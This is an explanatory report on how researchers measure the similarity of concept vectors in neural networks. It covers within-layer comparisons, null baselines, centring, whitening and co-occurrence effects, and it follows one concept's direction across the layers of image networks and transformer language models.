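# Measuring how similar concept representations are across the layers of a neural network

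## Concept vectors and the layers they are read from

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the field works with the idea that a network represents a concept, such as "striped" or "anger", as a direction in the space of the numbers it computes. The network computes these numbers in stages called layers, so a researcher who looks for "striped" at ten layers gets ten directions. How similar those directions are depends a good deal on what the researcher chooses to measure.

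### Activations and layers

A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write it as f_l(x), where x is the input, l is the layer and the list has m numbers. If m were 2, one could plot every activation on graph paper, and the same idea extends to an m in the thousands, with one axis per number. Each image's activation is a point in this activation space, and a collection of striped images gives a cloud of points.

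A layer in a convolutional network, the usual kind of image network, slides a set of small pattern detectors, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of responses. Both the number of filters and the size of the grid can change from layer to layer. In GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, the grid shrinks from 14 by 14 at one late layer to 7 by 7 at another, as Fong and Vedaldi (2018) note in *Net2Vec*. There are two common ways to turn such a stack of grids into one vector. Kim and colleagues flatten it, so that a 14 by 14 grid with 512 filters becomes a list of 100,352 numbers. Stripes on the left of the picture and stripes on the right then fall on different axes, and a vector can come to represent "stripes on the right", as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrate in *Explaining Explainability*. The other way is to average each filter's responses over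 its grid, which leaves 512 numbers and discards the location.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a different build. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation at every layer. Each layer takes in the current vector for a token, computes something from it and from the vectors of other tokens, and adds the result back:

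h_l = e + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_l

Here e is the token's embedding (its initial vector), and o_1 to o_l are the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its width is the same at every layer of a given model, and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in the largest.

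Vectors from layers 5 and 20 have the same width, so they can be compared entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream have no special standing, since one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation turns the vectors of all layers together, so the angle between any two of them stays the same. However, the shared width does not guarantee that layer 20 uses a direction in the way layer 5 did. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object to carrying a direction unchanged from one layer to another merely because the vectors in both have the same number of entries. They also note that the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed length has less effect in later layers.

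### Why a direction

The idea of a concept vector goes back to word embeddings, in which a language model assigns each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". If the difference between male and female is roughly the same vector across word pairs, then gender corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

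*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places and truthfulness. They have also found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Whether researchers find a direction also depends heavily on how they define the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99 percent accuracy. The model had a direction for ownership, which researchers would have missed if they had tested only for colour.

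Obtaining a vector is not evidence that the concept has a direction, because the procedures below return a vector for any input, including, as Kim and colleagues warn, a random set of images. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, gives two conditions for a vector to represent a concept. A flat boundary must separate activations with the concept from those without it, and the activations with the concept must be similar enough for one vector to represent most of them. In practice, both conditions hold roughly. Nicolson and colleagues report that the classifiers typically sort 80 to 95 percent of examples correctly.

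### Recipes for a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in one layer's activation space that represents a concept, whatever method was used to find it. Most methods require one set of inputs with the concept and one without it.

Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the activations of the two sets. Training looks for a vector v and a number b such that

v · a + b > 0 for activations a with the concept, and v · a + b ≤ 0 for the rest.

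The dot product v · a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The points where v · a + b equals zero form a flat boundary, and v is perpendicular to it and points towards the side with the concept. The vector v is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. Some concept sets contained as few as 30 images from a search engine. A CAV depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Comparing stripes with random photographs, for example, is a different contrast from comparing them with dots and meshes. In a skin-cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant.

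A simpler recipe needs no training. The difference-in-means vector is

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation on inputs with the concept and μ₀ the average on inputs without it. It runs from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other and ignores the shape of both.

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec learns one weight per filter, and does so for two separate tasks. To decide whether an image contains a dog, it averages each filter k over the grid to get Ā_k and computes

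σ(b + Σ_k w_k Ā_k),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To outline the dog, it works at each position of the grid and computes

σ(Σ_k w_k · 1(A_k > T_k)).

The term 1(A_k > T_k) equals 1 if the filter's response at that position exceeds a high threshold and 0 otherwise. Each threshold is set so that the filter's response exceeds it only 0.5 percent of the time. In both cases the list of weights w is the concept vector. Fong and Vedaldi obtained vectors for 682 concepts with outlines and 1,189 with whole-image labels. A concept with both kinds of label gets two vectors at the same layer. These need not match, because anything that tends to appear in pictures of dogs helps with the yes-or-no task, while only the dog's own pixels help with the outline.

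For language models there is also the averaged embedding of a word. One collects n sentences that contain the word, takes the activation h_l at the word's position in each, and averages:

e_l(word) = (1/n) Σ_i h_l(word in sentence i).

This recipe has no contrasting set, so whatever all words share at that layer stays in the vector. Subtracting the average over many other words removes this shared part and gives a difference-in-means vector.

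A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large set, and each direction in the set is an SAE feature. People name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them, so there may be no feature for a given concept.

The standard way to compare two vectors u and v from any of these recipes is cosine similarity,

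cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length drops out. For a CAV that is no loss, because one can double v and b without moving the boundary.

### Reading and writing directions

A classifier and a difference of means will usually return different vectors, even when given the same examples at the same layer. To see why, suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to both stripes and brightness, and the second responds only to brightness.

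| Image | Activation | Dot product with (1, −1) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Striped, dark | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |

The striped images average (2, 1) and the plain ones (1, 1), so the difference-in-means vector is (1, 0). This vector fails as a detector because the plain bright image scores 2 and the striped dark one scores 1, so no threshold sorts all four images correctly. The classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin has the direction (1, −1), which uses the second neuron to subtract the brightness. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues more generally that the weights of a linear model serve mainly to cancel the distractor, which is variation in the data that is unrelated to the concept. The weights therefore need not point along the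 signal they detect.

Adding (1, 0) to the activation of the plain dark image gives (1, 0), the activation of the striped dark image, so the rest of the network processes the image as striped. Adding (1, −1) instead gives an activation equivalent to two units of stripes and minus one of brightness, which no image in the table has. So (1, 0) is the writing direction for stripes, used to add them, and (1, −1) is the reading direction, used in a dot product to detect them. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, although both come from the same four images and are correct for their purposes.

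Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, join the two recipes by a single formula. They take the direction of

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d,

where Σ_W is the covariance matrix within the classes (how widely, and along which axes, the examples of one class spread), I is the identity matrix and λ is a number one is free to set. In the example, a λ near zero gives (1, −1), λ = 1 gives the direction (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0). They then tried the whole range on three language models, with truthfulness and sentiment as concepts, and held the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. The direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered the model best. Steering favoured directions nearer to the difference of means, and the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Still, it would be wrong to treat the difference of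 means as the writing direction by definition. For sentiment, something in between steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text served for both detecting and steering.

Image networks show much the same split. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial concepts to the training images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They could then compute the true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. At every convolutional layer of their VGG16 networks, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was, while the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. They add that two CAVs for one concept may also differ because of the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large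 weights during training) and, when there are few examples, the random seed.

Another cause is the units of the neurons' outputs. If the first neuron's output is multiplied by ten, the writing direction (1, 0) becomes (10, 0), but the reading direction (1, −1) becomes (0.1, −1), because its first weight has to shrink to give the same answer. The cosine between the two directions drops from 0.71 to 0.10, even though the layer encodes the same information. Yao and colleagues state the rule for any invertible matrix A: if activations change from h to Ah, a writing direction v becomes Av and a reading direction w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Comparing only vectors obtained by the same method removes the mismatch between the two rules, but some dependence on units remains, because in general only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve cosine similarity.

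### Three questions about similarity

Two papers from 2018 started this line of research. Earlier researchers had tried to match concepts to single filters, and Fong and Vedaldi objected that a network usually has far fewer filters than concepts to encode. At the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, their learned combinations of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 88 percent of concepts in the yes-or-no task and 76 percent in the outlining task. Kim and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in November 2017, used CAVs to test whether a concept influences how a network classifies images of a given class (the TCAV score). They ran the test at many layers and trained a new CAV at each, which left open how one concept's CAVs from different layers relate to one another.

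Similarity between concept representations can mean three things. The first is how similar two concepts, such as "striped" and "dotted", are at one layer. Both vectors are in the same space, so cosine similarity applies directly. The second is how similar one concept's representations are at two layers. If the layers differ in width, the dot product is undefined until the vectors are mapped into a common space. If the widths match, the dot product can be computed, but its meaning still has to be justified. The third is whether two layers arrange many concepts similarly, for example whether "striped" is near "dotted" and far from "anger" at both. To measure this, one computes the similarity of every pair of concepts at each layer and compares the two resulting tables, which are the same size regardless of the layers' widths.

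The answers can be completely different. Let "striped" be (1, 0) and "dotted" (0.6, 0.8) at an early layer, and let both turn by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), at a later one. The cosine between the two concepts is 0.6 at both layers, so the tables match, but the cosine between early "striped" and late "striped" is 0. Alternatively, let "striped" stay at (1, 0) and "dotted" move to (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between early and late "striped" is now 1, but the cosine between "striped" and "dotted" has gone from 0.6 to −0.6.

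## Comparing two concepts within one layer

Suppose the vectors for "striped" and "dotted" in the same layer have a cosine of 0.3. A step of length 1 along "striped" then moves 0.3 along "dotted", and the rest of the step is at right angles to "dotted". Whether 0.3 is high depends on the cosines between unrelated vectors in that layer and on how much each vector would change if it were estimated again. It also depends on the origin and units of the activation space, since changing either can make a cosine near 1 negative.

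### What unrelated vectors score

The null baseline is the similarity score that unrelated or random vectors would get under the same procedure. For random directions one can work it out by hand. Rotate the space until the first vector lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random vector v of length 1 is then simply v's first entry. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1, and on average they are all equal, so the square of the first entry averages 1/d. The cosines of random vectors therefore scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of

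1/√d.

In a residual stream of width 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016, and about 95 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero at this width but three in a layer of width 100, so raw cosines from layers of different widths are not comparable. Comparing more pairs also makes a large cosine more likely to occur by chance. A thousand concepts make 499,500 pairs, and even if every vector were random, the largest cosine among them would be about 0.07 at width 4,096.

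The baseline for random directions is usually too low for vectors computed from data. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, so vectors computed from them tend to align with the high-variance axes even when they don't represent a concept. If one of the 4,096 axes has a thousand times the variance of each of the others, the cosines between vectors drawn from that distribution have a standard deviation of about 0.16, ten times that for random directions.

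A better null comes from running the whole procedure on data that lacks the concept. Nicolson and colleagues train "random CAVs", for which both sets of images are random. Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels used to compute one of two difference-in-means vectors before comparing them. Their vectors had been carried from one language model to another by a linear map, in spaces with several thousand dimensions. In such a space, only one pair of random directions in twenty has a cosine above about 0.03. With shuffled labels, the corresponding threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the models and the concept, so an observed cosine of 0.5 would have exceeded the threshold in only some of these comparisons.

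### How reproducible a vector is

Even two vectors for the same concept are unlikely to have a cosine of 1, because every method for estimating them depends on the examples used. The noise floor is how much a concept's vector changes just from re-estimating it with different examples.

Nicolson and colleagues measure it as part of their routine. They train 30 CAVs for every concept at a layer, each with the same positive images and a different random set of negatives, and define the similarity of concepts 1 and 2 as the average

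(1 / (R(R − 1))) Σ_{r ≠ s} v₁^r · v₂^s,

where R is 30, v₁^r is the r-th CAV for concept 1, and every CAV has length 1. If both concepts are "striped", the formula gives the self-similarity of "striped", and whatever that lacks to 1 is the noise floor.

Noise also pulls down the cosine between different concepts. Treat each estimate as a true vector plus independent noise at right angles to everything else. If the self-similarities of the two concepts are r₁ and r₂, then

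observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂).

If two concept vectors each have a self-similarity of 0.5 and their true directions have a cosine of 0.8, their measured cosine would be only 0.4. A low cosine between two poorly estimated vectors is therefore weak evidence that the concepts differ, and it makes more sense to compare it with the self-similarities than with 1.

The correction fails if the noise in the two vectors is not independent. When two CAVs are trained against the same negative images, chance features of those images affect both vectors and raise their cosine, so the average above excludes pairs with the same random set. However, the 30 CAVs for a concept all use the same positive images. Their self-similarity therefore doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing different positive images, such as other pictures of stripes, and the real noise floor is probably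 higher.

### A shared mean

The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because their dot product is 99 and each has a squared length of 101. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The original value of 0.98 came almost entirely from the first coordinate, which is 10 in both activations.

Activations in language models share a common component that raises the cosine between unrelated words. In 2019, Ethayarajh compared the activations of randomly chosen words in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and found that their average cosine was well above zero in nearly every layer. In the last layer of GPT-2 it was close to 1, so two words with a cosine of 0.95 would have been less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine of random words from the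 score. The more common correction today is centring, which subtracts the mean activation from every vector before taking cosines.

The mean has to come from a large, separate sample. The −1 in the example is an artefact, because subtracting the midpoint of any two different vectors makes them exact opposites. The effect is weaker with more vectors. If k vectors centred on their own mean have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for any ten concepts.

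Difference-in-means vectors need no centring, since the common part cancels in the subtraction. However, the mean of the negative set acts as the origin, so the cosine between two concepts depends on which negative examples are used. Suppose that, measured from the average skin lesion, lesions with regular blood vessels lie at (1, 0), those with irregular vessels at (−1, 0), and those without visible vessels at (0, −2). If the average lesion is the negative example, "regular" and "irregular" have a cosine of −1. If the lesions without visible vessels are the negative examples, the vectors become (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and their cosine is 0.6 because both now mostly represent the presence of vessels.

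Something similar probably happened in Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer application. With random images as negatives, their classifiers for the medical concepts were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time. They switched to images that dermatologists had labelled as lacking the feature, which raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent but made opposite concepts appear similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, and they suspect that the shared negative set caused it. They concluded that neither set of vectors was fit for interpreting the model.

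The part that two concept vectors share can also be a legitimate part of their meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result by Park and colleagues that a language model represents a narrow concept as a sum. The vector for "corgi", for example, is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In an invented example, "dog" is (3, 0, 0), "corgi" is (3, 1, 0) and "greyhound" is (3, 0, 1). The two breeds have a cosine of 0.9 because both are dogs. If the negative set consists of other dogs, the "dog" part cancels and the cosine is 0. Both values are correct, because they measure the breeds' similarity relative to different things, first everything else and then other dogs.

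### Unequal axes

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the first axis counts four times as much as the second, the dot product becomes 4·1·1 + 1·(−1) = 3, both squared lengths become 4 + 1 = 5, and the cosine rises to 3/5, or 0.6. With a weight of k on the first axis, the cosine is (k − 1)/(k + 1), so changing k can give any value between −1 and 1 even though the two concepts stay the same.

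Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that, in the transformers they studied, one to three axes often accounted for most of the cosine similarity between words, and that these were not the axes that mattered most for the model's behaviour. They recommended subtracting each axis's mean and then dividing by its standard deviation. The problem persists in newer models. In Gemma-3-12B, one of three models Sadeghi and Becker tested, activations at the layer they used have a length of about 40,000, compared with 10 and 40 in the other two. Most of the length of Gemma's difference of means for sentiment lies along axes that do not help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

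In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus analysed simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. These models give every user and every film a vector and predict from the dot product of the two. Multiplying an axis by ten in all the user vectors and dividing it by ten in all the film vectors leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between films. Under one common form of regularisation, these rescaled versions all fit the training objective equally well, and Steck and colleagues could choose one in which every pair of different films had a cosine of exactly 0. Under another form, the scale is fixed by the regularisation rather than by anything about films. A similar freedom exists inside a neural network wherever the next layer's weights can compensate for a change of scale.

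Whitening is an attempt to settle the weights by a rule. It rescales and mixes the axes until every axis has variance 1 and no two are correlated. For two writing directions u and v, the cosine after whitening is

uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v / √( (uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A change of units by an invertible matrix A, which turns u into Au, also turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and A cancels from the formula. For reading directions, Σ takes the place of Σ⁻¹.

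In the four images of the earlier table (plain or striped, dark or bright), stripes and brightness are unrelated, since each combination occurs once. The difference of means is (1, 0) for stripes and (2, 2) for brightness. The cosine between these vectors is still 0.71, because the first neuron responds to both properties. Whitening removes this overlap. The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 5), so the whitened dot product of the two vectors is (4, −4) · (2, 2) = 0.

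Park, Choe and Veitch gave a theoretical reason for a measure of this kind in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary each without varying the other, as with the language of a word and its grammatical gender. They then ask for an inner product (a generalised dot product) under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. Their candidate, the causal inner product, is

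⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Here γ is the unembedding vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model scores a word as the next one by taking the dot product of its final activation with that word's unembedding vector. The formula is again whitening, but with the covariance computed over the vocabulary's unembedding vectors instead of over activations.

The derivation assumes that there are enough causally separable concepts to span the whole space. It also assumes that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the scores on two separable concepts are statistically independent, which is doubtful for a vocabulary full of rare names and word fragments. These assumptions still leave one free scale per concept, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 for simplicity. When they tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs of separable concepts were close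 to perpendicular. The argument concerns the unembedding vectors at the end of the network, so applying the same matrix at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, requires a further assumption.

The product is designed to make separable concepts perpendicular, so a value near 0 supports the assumptions but adds little information about the concepts. A large value for two concepts that should be separable is more informative, because it means that at least one of three things is wrong: the assumptions, the vectors or the claim that the concepts are separable.

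One can also test for independence without choosing an inner product. Muchane and colleagues describe the result of Park and colleagues as meaning that the reading direction of one concept is perpendicular to the writing direction of another. In the four images, the reading direction for stripes is (1, −1), and its dot product with (2, 2), the writing direction for brightness, is 0, so adding brightness leaves the stripe detector's score unchanged. The dot product of a reading and a writing direction stays the same under any change of units. Muchane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty that pushes features towards this condition, but they were unsure whether it achieved the independence they wanted.

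Whitening also has practical drawbacks. A covariance matrix for 4,096 axes has over eight million distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer examples than axes. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to its diagonal, but the cosine then depends on λ. Whitening gives an axis with hardly any variation the same weight as the rest, even if that variation is noise. The covariance also depends on which concepts happened to occur together in the sample.

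### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues studied the effect of co-occurrence using Elements, a set of artificial images in which they could control which properties appear together. Each image contains four objects. In the simple version, each object is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus; and spotted, striped or solid. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset and computed the cosine between every pair of CAVs.

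| Version | Rule for red and triangles | Cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| 3 | Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to the self-similarity of each concept |

"Red" and "triangle" mean different things in all three versions, and only how often they occur together changes. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if images of that concept score higher on the CAV than images without the concept. They also tested for this directly and found that pictures of triangles scored higher on the "red" CAV than random pictures did in versions 2 and 3, but not in version 1.

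The experiment cannot establish that the third network merged the two concepts into one direction. In version 3 of the data set, red triangles are the only red objects and the only triangles, so the positive images for "red" and "triangle" both show red triangles. The two CAVs would therefore converge whatever the network had learned. To test whether the network merged the concepts, one would have to show it red squares and green triangles, which it never saw in training.

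Mutually exclusive concepts showed the reverse effect. An object has only one colour, and the CAVs for red, green and blue had negative cosines with one another, so the vector for "red" also represented "not green" and "not blue". In a larger version with six colours and five shapes, the negative cosines were weaker. The formula for k vectors that add up to zero, −1/(k − 1), gives a similar pattern, with −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such neat groups would appear in photographs, where concepts seldom exclude one another so cleanly.

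Entanglement can mislead tests that use a CAV. The TCAV score of a concept is the share of a class's images for which

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v > 0,

where a is the activation for image x, h is the network's score for the class as a function of a, and ∇h is the direction in which that score rises fastest. So the TCAV score counts how often a small step along the concept vector v would make the class more likely. Random CAVs usually score about 0.5.

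For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers in version 1, as they should. In version 2, "red" also scored high. The network almost certainly did not rely on red, because triangles in version 2 could also be green or blue, and it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle.

The small cosine in version 2 was enough to cause this because the TCAV score is the fraction of images for which S(x) is positive, regardless of its size. Suppose the CAV for "red" is 0.2 times the triangle direction plus 0.98 times a pure red direction, and the class score depends on triangles but not on red. Then S(x) for "red" is a fifth of its value for "triangle", but it is positive for the same images, so both concepts get the same TCAV score.

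A high cosine between two concept activation vectors (CAVs) may reflect shared meaning, or it may reflect that the concepts appear together in the training data or only in the example pictures. The cosine alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concepts closest to "field" were "grass" and "earth", which similar meaning could explain. The concepts closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example pictures of hedges showed a hedge beside a road or path.

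Two concept directions can have a nonzero cosine because the layer has too few dimensions for every pair to be perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that a small network with more features than neurons can store them in directions that are not quite perpendicular, if few features are active at once. Nicolson and colleagues rule this out for Elements, where the neurons outnumber the concepts, but it could explain small cosines in a large language model.

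### Two vectors for the same concept

The cosine between two concept vectors can depend strongly on the methods used to compute them. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions in three language models, using a family of methods that ranges from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the difference of means. Directions near the best detector had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means for the same concept, which is far above chance for random directions but far below 1. A cosine of 0.4 between "truthful" and "positive", one computed with a classifier and the other with a difference of means, could therefore be as high as the cosine between two vectors for "truthful" computed with those two methods.

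The two ends also differed in detection and steering. The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of means. In steering for truthfulness, when both disturbed unrelated text equally, the best detector changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the detector at first steered 76 to 100 percent as strongly as the difference of means, but this fell to 22 to 54 percent when detection and steering used the same texts. These results cover three concepts and three models. The detectors were also computed from a formula, so a classifier trained in the usual way could behave somewhat differently.

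In this setting the cosine does predict something about behaviour. Assume that only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means d has an effect. A direction w should then steer, relative to d, with a strength of

(a_w / a_d) × cos(w, d),

where a_w and a_d are the largest pushes along w and d that stay within the permitted disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker compared this with the measured effect for 14 directions per model and concept, and the correlation was between 0.91 and 1.00. The actual values fit less well. For truthfulness near the best detector, the prediction was 0.33 in Qwen3.5-9B against a measured 0.25, but 0.33 in Gemma against a measured 0.64. Gemma's difference of means contains a large component that neither detects nor steers, which lowers its cosine with every other direction. So the cosine with a working steering vector ranked the directions of one model fairly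 well, and comparing its size between models would have been a mistake.

One can often remove the mismatch between recipes before comparing. For the exact covariance-adjusted classifier, multiplying the reading direction by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the direction of the difference of means. In the four images, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1). It turns the reading direction (1, −1) into (0.25, 0), which points the same way as the writing direction (1, 0), so the cosine between the two recipes' directions rises from 0.71 to 1. With a λ above zero, as in the language models, the conversion is only approximate.

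## Following one concept's direction from layer to layer

Rotating a layer's axes does not change the cosine between its "striped" and "dotted" vectors, because both vectors rotate together. But the cosine between "striped" at layer 5 and "striped" at layer 20 is guaranteed to stay the same only if the network's architecture requires both layers to rotate together.

### Which axes are free

In a plain network, where each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, the direction for "striped" might be (1, 0) at both layer 3 and layer 4, which gives a cosine of 1. If each layer has two neurons, swapping the two in layer 4, together with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But "striped" at layer 4 is now (0, 1), and its cosine with "striped" at layer 3 is 0. In a layer with thousands of neurons, reordering them can produce a wide range of cosines,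 none more correct than the others.

If the layers are linear, there is even more freedom. One can multiply the activations of layer 4 by any rotation R and let the weights W of layer 5 undo it:

(W R⁻¹)(R h₄) = W h₄.

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This rules out most rotations but still allows the neurons to be reordered, so the cosine between layers still depends on an arbitrary choice. If the layers have different widths, the cosine is undefined. Padding the shorter vector with zeros doesn't help, because one would still have to decide which neurons in the two layers correspond.

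A transformer's residual stream removes most of this freedom, because each layer only adds to the running sum:

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),

where f_l(h_l) is the layer's own output. Suppose one tries to rotate h_{l+1} and leave h_l alone. The right-hand side would have to become R h_l + R f_l(h_l). Changing the layer's weights can produce the second term, but h_l reaches the sum by plain addition, and there are no weights on that path that could rotate it. The equation therefore holds only if h_l has already undergone the same rotation, and so has every layer before it. What remains is the single rotation of the whole space that Elhage and colleagues described, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

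The cosine between two layers of a residual stream is a property of the model. Image networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50, are an intermediate case. They keep a running sum within each stage but change its width between stages, so the cosine is defined only between layers in the same stage.

### What a low cosine leaves open

Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the difference-in-means vector d grows by addition too. For a token at a fixed position in the text, its value at a later layer m is

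d_m = d_l + Δ_{l+1} + … + Δ_m,

where Δ_k is layer k's average contribution on inputs with the concept minus its average contribution on inputs without it.

Suppose d is (1, 0) at layer 5 and the layers up to 20 add (0, 3). At layer 20, d is (1, 3), and its cosine with the earlier vector is 0.32. The original component is unchanged, since the dot product with (1, 0) still differs by 1 between inputs with and without the concept, as it did at layer 5. Now suppose d at layer 20 is (0.2, 0.6) instead. The cosine is again 0.32, but the layers in between have removed four fifths of the original component. Distinguishing the two cases requires the lengths of the vectors, which are lost if every vector is scaled to length 1. The ratio d₅ · d₂₀ / |d₅|², for example, uses the unscaled vectors and is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

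Researchers usually plot these cosines as a heatmap, a square grid whose cell (i, j) contains the cosine between the vectors from layers i and j. In an early example, from work on steering Llama 2 that first circulated in 2023, Rimsky and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy at every layer. Vectors from neighbouring layers were the most similar, and the cosine fell with the distance between layers.

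It is tempting to read such a bright diagonal as a concept that develops gradually, but addition alone produces one. Suppose every layer adds a contribution Δ of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that no layer continues what another began. The cosine between layers l and m, with l the earlier, is then

√(l / m).

If each layer added a vector of equal size, orthogonal to all the earlier ones, the cosine similarity between a concept's directions at layers i and j (with i < j) would be √(i/j). That is 0.98 between layers 20 and 21, 0.5 between layers 5 and 20, and 0.22 between layers 1 and 20. The bright band along the diagonal of a similarity heatmap would also widen with depth, because each new contribution is small compared with the sum so far. We can learn something about the concept from a heatmap only where it departs from this pattern.

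### Geometric Evolution Maps

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how far concept directions turn across the layers of 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. In the second version, from August 2026, Henry withdrew several claims made in the first, from May.

Henry used 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation, certainty and deception, which gives 493 combinations of model and concept. For each concept, language models wrote about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and a matched one intended not to. Henry computed the difference-in-means vector at every layer from the activation of the last token. When people rated a sample of the sentences, those intended not to express moral valence, causation or deception often expressed the opposite, so the vectors for these three contrast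 each concept with its opposite instead of its absence.

To choose which layers to compare, Henry measured how well each layer separates the two sets of sentences:

S(l) = |μ₁ − μ₀| / √( ½ (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀) ).

The numerator is the distance between the two average activations, and tr Σ is the variance of one set summed over all axes. S rises and falls with depth, and Henry cuts the network into segments at the low points between peaks. A concept has 2.21 segments per model on average. The entry-exit cosine of a segment is

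|u_start · u_end|,

where u is the difference-in-means vector scaled to length 1, taken at the segment's first and last layers.

The cosine averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations, equivalent to an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 percent. Model averages ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B, with no consistent trend by model size.

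Part of any such drop is estimation noise. To measure it, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed a vector from each half at the same layer. The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. Henry calls this the estimator's noise floor. It is what this report earlier called a self-similarity, the score to expect if the direction did not change. An eighth model, Gemma-2-2b, reached only 0.760, which suggests that 250 pairs are too few to estimate its directions reliably.

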